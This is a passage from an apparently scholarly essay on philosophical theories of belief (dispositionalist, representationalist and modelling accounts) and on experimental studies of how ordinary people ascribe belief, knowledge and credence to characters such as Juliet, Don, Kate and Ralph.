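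Schwitzgebel considers the worry that this would only make Daniel defensive, and says the evidence on how best to confront prejudice is mixed. Another worry is that Daniel might relax, because his behaviour would no longer conflict with what he fully believes, but Schwitzgebel doubts that many people would react that way. He adds that some people may be wiser in their conduct than in their opinions, such as a woman who says money hardly matters but makes choices that suggest otherwise. He admits that his argument depends partly on guesses about how people will respond.

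Schwitzgebel's definition can also let people think too well of themselves. Smithies's Julian feels convinced that his own race is superior but never acts on it. On Schwitzgebel's theory, Julian can tell himself that he doesn't fully believe it, while on the affirmation account he has to admit that he does. So the definition makes a person more honest with himself only when his conduct is worse than his judgements. Schwitzgebel could reply that people like Daniel are much more common than people like Julian. That is probably true, but it is a fact about how people tend to fail, not about what belief is.

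Schwitzgebel and his opponents agree about what Daniel thinks, feels and does. They disagree about which part of it to call "belief", and usefulness is a good reason for choosing a word. Practical reasons would be the wrong kind if Schwitzgebel were using them to establish the facts about Daniel. A nervous patient may be better off thinking that her operation is safe, but that is no evidence that it is. Schwitzgebel compares asking which account of belief is really true to asking whether an ace is really the highest card, whatever the game.

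The practical argument therefore can't settle the matter for anyone who denies that the case is open. Smithies denies this because he thinks Daniel's conviction is already a belief. Others think that psychologists can discover what beliefs are, as chemists discovered what water is. In his replies to readers in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, Schwitzgebel (2022) partly accepts this point. He says that if the mind turned out to store beliefs as his opponents suppose, there would be stronger scientific reasons to use the word "belief" their way, though perhaps not decisive ones.

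### Beliefs as stored representations

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum think psychologists have already found good evidence for such stored beliefs. They are representationalists, who hold that believing a proposition means having a mental representation of it, something like a sentence in the mind, that plays the right part in reasoning and action. They object that Schwitzgebel can't explain what psychologists know about how people acquire, store and change beliefs.

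One of their examples is an experiment that Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith published in 1959. People spent a long time on the boring and pointless task of turning knobs. The experimenters then paid them either 1 dollar or 20 dollars to tell the next person that it had been fun. Afterwards, those paid 1 dollar rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid 20 did. The usual explanation is that 20 dollars seemed a good enough reason to lie, while those paid 1 dollar were uncomfortable thinking they had lied for almost nothing, and so came to believe that the task had been fun.

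Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite the "sleeper effect", in which people reject a claim because they distrust its source, then grow more confident of it as they stop associating it with that source. They ask how a disposition could grow stronger when nobody has exercised it. In another example, people sort cards more slowly and make more mistakes when asked for the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts than when asked for the spades and clubs. Both requests pick out the same cards, so the difference seems to come from how people represent the task.

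Schwitzgebel can state all of these findings in terms of dispositions. The people paid 1 dollar became readier to call the task fun, and the distrustful reader became readier to repeat the claim. The objection is right that he can't explain these changes just by saying that they occurred. But he can accept that representations explain them. He allows that a stored sentence might give a person the right profile of dispositions, and says only that having the profile is what makes her a believer.

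Schwitzgebel supports this with an alien, Alpha-1, whose insides nobody has examined. Alpha-1 says that there is beer in the fridge, goes to get one, is surprised to find none and thinks "there's beer in the fridge, yes!" He says this is enough for us to call Alpha-1 a believer, whatever is going on inside. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could compare Alpha-1 to a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, which many philosophers would say is not water. The comparison works only if we care about belief in the way we care about chemical substances. When we ask what a visitor to Earth believes, we usually want to know what to expect of it, and we can learn that from its dispositional profile.

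Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose that Juliet stores two contradictory beliefs in separate fragments of memory. On their view, she retrieves the egalitarian belief when she speaks and consciously plans, while the racist one guides her less deliberate behaviour. This would explain why she never notices the contradiction. It is less convincing about hiring an office manager, because choosing whom to appoint is a clear case of conscious planning.

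### Are beliefs more like information than like habits?

Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, also defend stored representations. They think that in-between cases are of several kinds. Twenty years after university, someone may be unable to recall that a friend there was called Konstantin, but still able to pick the name out of a list. They say that he still has the name stored and is losing access to it. They think Antonio, who is sure of God in church but not in a debate, has two contradictory beliefs. In their view, a version of Juliet who says that all races are equally beautiful but responds more favourably to pictures of conventional white beauty has one belief, and a state below consciousness that conflicts with it.

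Moore and Botterill complain that "partly matches the profile" covers all these cases without distinguishing them. The criticism of the label is fair, but Schwitzgebel does distinguish patterns of partial match, including forgetting, self-deception and failing to put two and two together. Their own explanation of Juliet suits a momentary response to a picture better than a grade. They say that states like hers affect behaviour only when her conscious attention is elsewhere, or through processes she doesn't consciously control, but Juliet is paying attention to the essay when she grades it unfairly.

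Their main argument develops Chisholm's point that what someone does with a belief depends on what else she believes and wants. Socrates believed that the cup held enough hemlock to kill him, and he drank it. One person who believes that it is 6.30 a.m. may go back to sleep, while another may get up to catch a train. Moore and Botterill allow that the belief about beer has something like a profile, but only because people in the same culture tend to want the same things. Most people who believe that Napoleon died on St Helena do nothing in particular about it. Moore and Botterill conclude that beliefs are information that people can use in any number of ways. They compare defining a belief by its effects to defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes with each means of transport.

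The Napoleon example is a weaker objection than it seems. Someone who believes that he died on St Helena would be surprised to read that he died in Paris, and would conclude that he died on an island, whatever she wants. The example of 6.30 a.m. is harder to answer. A person might do endlessly many things about it, and they belong together because each would make sense if it were 6.30. So we can't explain why something belongs in the profile without mentioning the believed proposition. Schwitzgebel can accept this, since he isn't trying to avoid mentioning it, but it suggests that we understand the profile through the proposition and not the other way round.

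Moore and Botterill also deny that representationalists must answer yes or no when asked whether Juliet has the belief. They say that having a representation of a proposition isn't enough to settle whether a person believes it, because the representation may affect only some of her thinking, or affect it only rarely. This makes room for in-between cases, but it is a large concession to Schwitzgebel. If Juliet can have the representation without clearly having the belief, then believing must involve more than having the representation. Whether she believes the proposition seems to depend on how widely the representation affects what she does, feels and concludes, which is very close to her dispositional profile.

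### Schwitzgebel's reply

Schwitzgebel answers the representationalists in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, which raises three problems for them. The chapter appears in *The Nature of Belief*, a 2026 volume he edited with Jonathan Jong.

The problem of causal specification is to say which representation produced a particular action. Suppose a woman gets up to fetch a beer. She believes that there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge, and that there is some of Dan's favourite beer in the kitchen. If each belief is a separate item in memory, there should be a definite answer to which of them, or which combination, made her get up, but it is hard to believe that there is one.

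The problem of tacit belief concerns how many representations a person stores. Almost everyone who believes that there are eight planets would also say, if asked, that there are fewer than 127. It seems absurd that people store a separate representation for each such number, so representationalists usually say that people infer these answers from a few stored representations. Representationalists then have to say which ones are stored. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that experiments can help because, other things being equal, people should take longer to agree to something they have to work out than to something they have stored. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that a person's knowledge of the planets divides neatly into stored sentences and conclusions from them.

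The problem of indiscrete belief is how to describe beliefs that change gradually or fall between believing and not believing. On the representationalist view, a sentence is either stored in the mind or not, but a man can take decades to forget his friend's name. Representationalists have the better answer in this case, because access to a stored name can come in degrees even if storage doesn't. Their answer is weaker for a child who is slowly learning what Pilgrims were, because it is unclear which sentence she has had stored all along.

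These problems are most serious for someone who takes "a sentence in the mind" literally. Schwitzgebel argues that a representationalist who doesn't take it literally faces a dilemma. If she says that anyone with the right profile stores a representation, she agrees with him and has only chosen a misleading way of saying so. If she makes definite claims about how memory works, they may turn out to be false. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum make such claims and see that as a strength, because a theory that could be refuted gives psychologists something to investigate. Schwitzgebel's theory is less likely to be refuted, but it also explains less.

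### Ascribing a belief as making a model

Crane and Farkas's *Lack of Attitude* (2026), in the same volume, rejects both theories. They compare beliefs with character traits. We explain what people do by calling them generous or shy, although no stable feature of the person may correspond exactly to the word. They think that when we say what somebody believes, we are likewise giving a model of her unconscious dispositions, not reporting a definite, lasting state. The model is useful partly because it leaves out some detail.

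Crane and Farkas's earlier paper *The Limits of the Doxastic* (2022) shows how this applies to Juliet. They agree with Schwitzgebel that once we know all of a person's dispositions, there is nothing more to find out about her unconscious mind. But they think he is too quick to sort those dispositions by how well they fit a belief. Somebody who keeps hiring men may think women are just as clever but feel more comfortable with men. Juliet may likewise prefer white students and let that preference influence her evaluations, or she may be in two minds about whether the races are equally intelligent. They suggest testing the first explanation by seeing whether her likes and dislikes distort her evaluations where race isn't involved, but say there may be no fact about her that makes one explanation correct and the other wrong.

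So for Crane and Farkas a state can be in between belief and preference, as well as in between believing and not believing. This is a useful correction, since a low grade can come from dislike as easily as from a low opinion of the student's ability. But it fits Juliet's surprise less well. We can be surprised by a clever remark from someone we like, because we didn't expect it. So her surprise seems to belong to the part of her profile that concerns what is true, whatever we say about her grading.

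Crane and Farkas also doubt that finding out what we believe is always different from making up our minds. Sally knows how farmers treat dairy cows and is certain that cows can suffer, but her children like cheese. Sometimes she buys milk from a farm that claims to treat its animals well, and sometimes she forgets. When she thinks it over, she may conclude that she never really thought cows mattered enough for her to change her habits, or that she has strong views about their suffering and must become a vegan. She could reach either conclusion from the same dispositions, and Crane and Farkas deny that one must be a discovery and the other a decision. On their view, her judgement makes definite something that was indefinite before.

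The judgement can then change what it describes, because making it usually strengthens the dispositions that agree with it. If Sally decides that she has always cared about cows, she is more likely to act like someone who does. This has worked less well for Juliet, who has judged many times that the races are equally intelligent but still has to make an effort to hear what her black students are saying.

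## Whether ordinary speakers use one concept of belief or two

Juliet's colleagues and students also talk about what she believes, and they don't all want to know the same thing. Schwitzgebel distinguishes two roles for such talk. In its testimonial role, we use "she believes it" to report what a person would say, almost as if we were quoting her. In its predictive-explanatory role, we use it to predict and explain what she does. If you hear that a teacher believes her class starts at 2 p.m., you can conclude both that she would give that time if asked and that she will try to be there by then.

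Ralph, a philosophy professor in one of Schwitzgebel's examples, argues sincerely and well that women are as intelligent as men, but it takes more to impress him with a woman's essay than with a man's. If someone asked him whether he believed in equality, he would say yes, and a description of how he reacts to cashiers would miss the point of the question. One evening he comes home praising Michael, Nestor, James and Kyle, the brilliant new students in his seminar. When his wife asks about Valery and Svitlana, he says they somehow don't seem quite as promising. She asks whether he really believes that women are as intelligent as men. Years later, after working with many brilliant women, Ralph might himself say that deep down he didn't believe it then.

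Neither Ralph nor his wife seems to misuse the word "believe". Perhaps it expresses one concept, which we apply using several kinds of evidence, or perhaps it expresses two. Schwitzgebel thinks that in everyday talk we assume a person's words and conduct both reflect a single thing, what she believes. He thinks this assumption fails for people like Ralph. In the past fifteen years, philosophers and psychologists have run experiments on how people without philosophical training ascribe beliefs.

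### When words and deeds conflict

Rose, Buckwalter and Turri (2014), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Actions*, told 121 participants a story about Capgras delusion. Don recovers from a brain injury but tells his friends, family and doctors that an impostor has replaced his wife, Katherine. In one version he still eats with her, goes to the movies with her and shares a bed with her, as most such patients would. In the other he refuses to do any of these things. At least 90 per cent of every group said that Don believed his wife had been replaced, or that on some level he thought so, and his conduct made no detectable difference. If people judged beliefs by deeds, far fewer should have ascribed this belief to the Don who lives happily with the supposed impostor.

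The researchers then varied how often Don says that Katherine is an impostor. Some of 202 new participants read that he told her so once and never again, and others read that he said it every day. In both versions he treats her as his wife. Participants rated statements about him from -3 (strong disagreement) to 3 (strong agreement). When Don said it once, they tended to deny that he believed Katherine was an impostor (an average of -0.76) and to agree that he believed she was his wife (0.88). When he said it every day, they agreed that he believed she was an impostor (1.54) and were close to neutral about whether he believed she was his wife (-0.35).

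So people don't automatically give words more weight than actions. A single remark might be a bad joke or a moment of confusion, and people set it aside in favour of how Don lives. A remark he makes every day is harder to explain unless he means it. A further experiment, in which Don tells his boss every day that the boss is really a foreign spy, supports this reading. If Don had a delusional disorder, people agreed fairly firmly that he believed this, with an average of 5.43 on a scale from 1 to 7. If he only had a passion for mystery novels, the average was 4.27, barely above the midpoint, presumably because many people thought he might be playing a game.

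People were also willing to ascribe conflicting attitudes to Don. When 27 participants rated both statements about what he thinks at least on some level, the averages were 1.63 for "Katherine is an impostor" and 0.70 for "Katherine is his wife". This is some evidence that people don't accept the principle that nobody can believe both a proposition and its negation. But we can't tell from the averages how many participants agreed with both statements, and the phrase "at least on some level" encourages a generous answer. Another group answered the same questions worded with "believes" and agreed only that he believed she was an impostor.

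In *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief* (2017), Rose, Machery and colleagues presented Don's story to 26 groups of people in 22 countries and 17 languages, including Bedouin in Israel and the Nasa people of Colombia. Of the 5,554 people who understood the story, 91 per cent said that Don believed Katherine was an impostor when he avoided her, and 80 per cent said so when he carried on as before. People in Iran were divided about the second version, and people in Guangzhou, China, were nearly as divided.

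The researchers propose that people rank sincere assertion above conduct, so that conduct affects whether they ascribe a belief only when they have no sincere assertion to go on. If everybody did this, Don's conduct would have made no difference, but the proportion who denied that he had the belief rose from 9 to 20 per cent. The researchers allow that a minority may not follow the rule. They also suggest testing it on people without delusions, such as those with implicit racial bias. An earlier experiment, part of a dispute about knowledge, had come close to doing so.

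### Knowing without believing

Philosophers have mostly held that knowing something requires believing it. In 1966 Colin Radford described Jean, who feels certain that he knows no English history. When quizzed, Jean gives the right dates for the death of Queen Elizabeth I and several other events, though he feels that he is guessing. Radford thought that Jean knew the date of her death without believing it. David Armstrong replied that the case was too unclear to test a theory. Radford suspected that philosophers disagreed with him because they had learned their definition of knowledge from too few examples. If he was right, people who have never studied the definition should be more likely to agree with him.

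Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, tested this on passers-by at the University of Wisconsin, who each read one of five stories. Kate has learned the date of Queen Elizabeth's death for an exam, but panics in the last minute and writes down the right year, thinking she is guessing. Ben drives towards the closed bridge. Juliet, who in this version is prejudiced against student athletes, openly affirms that they are as capable as her other students and has seen figures that show it, but still treats them as less intelligent. Jamie has been watching a film in which aliens hatch in taps, and shouts at her friend not to turn on the water. Tim insists that his wife would never cheat on him, though she once confessed to it, and he is anxious whenever she comes home late.

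For each story, thirty people said whether the character knew the fact in question, and thirty others said whether the character believed it.

| Character | Fact | Knows it | Believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kate | Elizabeth died in 1603 | 87% | 37% |
| Ben | The bridge is closed | 67% | 50% |
| Juliet | The athletes are as capable as her other students | 63% | 23% |
| Jamie | Only water will come out of the tap | 83% | 30% |
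| Tim | His wife is cheating on him | 87% | 67% |

With groups of this size, the differences for Ben and Tim could be due to chance, but the other three are too large for that.

The answers about Juliet are hard to reconcile with the idea that people give sincere words priority over conduct when they judge what someone believes. She says that athletes are as capable as anyone, but only 7 people in 30 said that she believed it. Tim denies that his wife is cheating, and 20 in 30 said that he believed she was. Tim may protest too much to be sincere, but Juliet gives no sign of insincerity. Don could think that his wife was an impostor and still enjoy the impostor's company, but it is hard to see why Juliet would explain the basics only to athletes if she had no doubts about them. People may give conduct more weight when it has only one natural explanation.

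Rose and Schaffer (2013), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, defend the orthodox view. They explain the answers about Juliet by an effect found in other experiments, where people's moral opinion of a character influences what they say she knows and believes. This may be part of the explanation, though researchers disagree about how the effect works. Rose and Schaffer think that Kate does believe Elizabeth died in 1603, because she still has the date in memory, and that participants denied it because they took the question to be about what she was consciously thinking. They therefore asked whether Kate still believed it "in the sense that she still held the information in her mind". About 60 per cent of people then said that she both knew and believed it. But this wording specifies what "believe" means, so the answers show that people think Kate has the information, not that they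 would call it a belief without being prompted.

Myers-Schulz, in the blog post *knowing that p without believing that p*, draws on Ryle's suggestion that "know" is a capacity verb and "believe" a tendency verb. A person can have a capacity she rarely uses. Kate can produce the right date, and does so once, under pressure. Juliet can judge athletes' abilities correctly, and does so when she looks at the figures, but she doesn't tend to. If belief is a tendency, people can consistently say that each woman knows something she doesn't believe.

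Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2013), in *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)*, added four studies. In one, about a border collie named Cassie who barks four times when asked what two plus two is, 28 per cent of participants said that she knew the answer but didn't believe it. The researchers suggest that belief, unlike knowledge, requires conviction or mental assent. This is close to the affirmation account, and it fits the answers about Kate, who has no conviction about 1603, but not the answers about Juliet, who has plenty of conviction.

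Most people denied the belief both to Kate, who doesn't affirm what she knows, and to Juliet, who affirms it but doesn't live accordingly. Someone with only the affirmation account in mind should have said that Juliet believed it, and someone with only the action account in mind had no reason to count Kate's lack of conviction against her having the belief. These answers fit a single concept that requires both affirmation and suitable conduct better than they fit either account alone. However, they come from about sixty people, all on one campus.

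### Thin and thick belief

Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2013), in *Belief through thick and thin*, explain the results about knowledge by distinguishing two concepts of belief. To have a thin belief, a person need only represent something as true and store it as information. To have a thick belief, she must also, for example, like it that the proposition is true, endorse it emotionally, avow it, or promote an agenda that makes sense in light of it. In one of their examples, Michael is a politician who knows exactly why an aid bill would help the poor and used to say so in his speeches. On the day of the vote he does nothing to support it, though he easily could. He has a thin belief that the bill is important but seems to lack a thick one. On this theory, knowledge requires only thin belief, and people who say that someone knows something but doesn't believe it have thick belief in mind.

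One study on this question used a story by Murray and colleagues about Karen, whose parents taught her at home that the earth is the centre of the universe. In her university physics exam she correctly marks "The earth revolves around the sun" as true, but she still holds that it doesn't. The 329 participants were in three groups. In the first, which read the original story, 11 per cent said that Karen believed the earth revolves around the sun. The second group read an extra sentence in which she tells her friends that she "cannot deny the evidence", and 61 per cent said that she believed it. The third group read the original story but was asked instead whether Karen thinks so "at least on some level", and 66 per cent said yes. With the original question, 37 per cent said that she knew it without believing it, compared with 12 per cent with the new one.

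The extra sentence suggests that the evidence has changed Karen's mind, so it does more than add warmth to something she already accepted. The proportion who said that she *knew* the earth revolves around the sun also rose, from 45 to 82 per cent.

The new question has a similar problem. In a follow-up with 64 people, the researchers added "at least on some level" to the question about knowledge too. With the original story, 80 per cent now said that on some level Karen knew, compared with 47 per cent who had said she knew when the question lacked the phrase. The new participants may have been more willing to say yes in general, as 81 per cent of them also said that on some level she thought so. Still, the phrase seems to make people more likely to attribute knowledge as well as belief. If we don't infer two concepts of knowledge from this, we should be cautious about inferring two concepts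 of belief.

Even if the distinction between thick and thin belief is real, it differs from the split between affirmation and action. Avowing a proposition and promoting an agenda based on it are both ways of having a thick belief. Juliet avows racial equality and campaigns for it, so she believes in it thickly, although this belief has little effect on how she grades. She cares a great deal about racial equality, whereas Michael doesn't care enough about something he accepts. The thin concept doesn't settle whether Juliet also believes the opposite. A thin belief requires neither assent nor any particular conduct, so we would need some other way to find out whether she stores "black students are less intelligent" as information.

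### Beliefs that mark who we are

Westra, in *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition*, begins with two people who seem to have false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. Anne then moves it to a box, and when Sally comes back she looks in the basket. George, a supporter of the QAnon conspiracy theory, told a television interviewer in 2021 that Donald Trump was still president and was running the government and the military. Sally would change her mind at once if we showed her the marble in the box, but George would probably explain away whatever we showed him.

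The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen would say that Sally and George have attitudes of different kinds. Sally's is a factual belief, which guides a person's actions in any setting and responds to evidence. Van Leeuwen calls the attitude that many people take to religious doctrines "religious credence". It is more like make-believe, and its function is to maintain a person's social identity. Westra, who doesn't endorse this view, describes some of the evidence for it. The anthropologist Scott Atran observed that some supernatural beliefs of the Maya-speaking Itza', taken literally, imply that someone eating a pork chop might be a cannibal. The Itza' don't act as if this were so. Similarly, millions of people accepted the "PizzaGate" story that Democrats were running a child abuse ring in the basement of a Washington restaurant. One man went there with a rifle to free the children. Others only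 shared the story and left the restaurant bad reviews.

Price's half-believer, who is devout only on Sundays, fits this distinction well. But on Sundays he does more than affirm his religion. He gets up, goes to church and kneels, and believers elsewhere fast or go on pilgrimages. So a credence guides conduct in some settings and not in others, and the same is true of many factual beliefs. Ben's factual belief that the bridge is closed, which no community cares about, guides him when he announces his route but not when he drives.

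Westra's own claim is about our concepts, not the attitudes themselves. He argues that we use an epistemic concept of belief to track what people take to be true, so that we can predict what they will do. We use a symbolic concept to track the views that mark someone as a member of a community, and to hold that person to them. If Sally looked in the box first, we would conclude that we had been wrong about what she believed. But if George admitted that Trump wasn't in power, his friends might accuse him of disloyalty. Westra calls this second practice mindshaping because it makes people more predictable by putting pressure on them, whereas in mindreading we only try to work out what they think.

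This helps to explain why Ralph's wife reproaches him, as people do when someone fails to live up to a commitment, rather than simply concluding that he has a low opinion of women and adjusting her predictions. If his belief in equality is symbolic in Westra's sense, it brings expectations about his conduct. Westra's example of a hypocrite publicly condemns performance-enhancing drugs but secretly takes them, and we condemn him for what he does. George's friends hold George accountable mainly for what he says, while Ralph's wife holds Ralph accountable for how he treats his students. The symbolic concept is therefore a poor match for the affirmation account, on which a person's conduct doesn't affect whether she has the belief.

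The epistemic concept also differs from the action account. Sally would tell anybody who asked that her marble was in the basket, and we ascribe a belief to her partly to predict such answers. Juliet doesn't fall neatly under either ordinary concept. Her view about race looks epistemic because she holds it after examining the research, but it is also tied to her liberal values. Kaipeng's Stoic opinion about death may not matter to any community.

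### "Thinks" and "believes"

Part of Westra's evidence is that English speakers use "think" and "believe" somewhat differently. Many American households have put up signs that begin "In this house, we believe" and go on to list political commitments, and "we think" would sound much weaker. In one pair of cases from an experiment by Larisa Heiphetz, Casey Landers and Van Leeuwen, two women refuse aspirin for a headache. One has tried it many times without success, and the other belongs to a church that teaches that prayer cures illness and medicine doesn't. Across such pairs, people chose "thinks" 62 per cent of the time for the matter-of-fact cases and "believes" 74 per cent of the time for the religious ones. Van Leeuwen and others found similar differences between pairs of words in most of the five languages they studied.

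Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025), in *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, extended the test beyond religion. In one story, Adam hears a rumour that his childhood friend John stole money from a charity, and he doesn't accept it. Some participants read that Adam is going by the evidence and would accept John's guilt if the evidence were strong. Others read that he wants to be a loyal friend and would have trouble accepting John's guilt whatever the evidence. Across four such pairs of stories and 383 participants, the odds that a participant chose "believes" over "thinks" were about 2.4 times as high when the character held the view out of loyalty, faith or a similar commitment. Participants were also more willing to say that such a character had "decided to believe" it, and less willing to describe the belief as a probability. The differences remained when the researchers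 took account of how certain each character seemed.

In their last study, Alex tells a survey company "I believe that there is alien life on earth", and Blaine says "I think that there is alien life on earth". Some participants judged which of them had later given 1,000 dollars anonymously to scientists who study threats from aliens, which makes sense only if there are aliens. Others judged which had become a spokesperson for a club of alien enthusiasts, which can be a good way of showing allegiance whether or not there are any. Across five such claims, participants were more inclined to pick the character who said "think" for actions of the first kind than for actions of the second, by about 0.6 of a point on a seven-point scale.

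But people leaned towards Alex for both kinds of action. The researchers think this is because Alex seemed more certain. Whatever the reason, the result counts against matching "believes" with affirmation and "thinks" with action. If "I believe" suggested only a willingness to affirm, people should have expected Blaine to make the anonymous donation.

We might also doubt that a difference between two words shows a difference between two concepts. "Commence" suits a ceremony better than "start" does, but nobody concludes that there are two kinds of starting. Holguín (2022) holds in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing* that there are strong reasons to believe that thinking just is believing. Vesga and colleagues accept that their studies weren't designed to rule out a one-concept explanation, on which people simply recognise that loyalty can make a belief less responsive to evidence. They reply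 that in other experiments many people judged a character's belief to be better justified when it was loyal than when the evidence supported it. This shows that people don't always regard loyalty as a distortion, but they could still have a single concept of belief and a generous view of what justifies one.

### What usage can show about belief itself

These experiments tell us directly only how people ascribe beliefs, not what belief is. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel don't think that passers-by can settle a philosophical dispute, but they do think that the answers undermine the charge that it is plainly counterintuitive to separate knowledge from belief. In their first study, Rose and colleagues allow that philosophers may recommend a different use of the word "belief", though they are inclined to count a large departure from ordinary use as a disadvantage.

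A possible reply is that in everyday talk your beliefs are what you sincerely endorse and your knowledge is the information you have, as the forum post *what believing usually is* suggests in discussing the story of Tim. This would explain why fewer people said that Tim believed his wife was cheating than said that he knew it. But two-thirds of people still said that he believed it, although he rejects the idea whenever it occurs to him, and most people denied that Juliet believed something she sincerely endorses.

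Vesga and colleagues go further. They think that if people distinguish two kinds of belief when they explain one another's behaviour, they are plausibly tracking a real difference in the mind, so the results indirectly support the view that there are two kinds. Westra's argument suggests that this support is slight. Everybody in the dispute agrees that some beliefs change readily with the evidence and others resist it. Van Leeuwen explains this by two kinds of attitude. Mandelbaum explains it by a single kind, which people store in fragments and protect when it matters to their identity. On either view, two concepts would be useful for predicting how others will behave, so we should expect people to develop them. Since both theories predict the results about equally well, the results give us little reason to prefer one of them.

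Usage is more relevant to the argument about Kaipeng, because some of its claims are about what counts as believing. Philosophers often defend such claims by appealing to what we would naturally say, and the experiments show that people say different things about different cases. But the experiments don't show whether the participants who denied that Juliet had the belief meant it literally. Smithies could say that they were conveying that much else in her mind conflicts with the belief. Most of these participants also had to answer yes or no, so they couldn't say that Juliet was somewhere in between.

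None of these experiments asked people directly whether a character believed something in one sense and not in another. We could test this without using the word "sense". Suppose the organiser of a debate says "Ralph believes that women are as intelligent as men", and Svitlana, after a term in Ralph's seminar, says "Ralph doesn't believe that". We could then ask people whether the two disagree. If "believes" has two senses, as "bank" does, and each speaker means a different one, they don't disagree. If people said that both speakers were right and weren't contradicting each other, this would be good evidence of two concepts. If people said that one speaker must be wrong, or that neither was quite right, this would suggest that both speakers were using the same concept.
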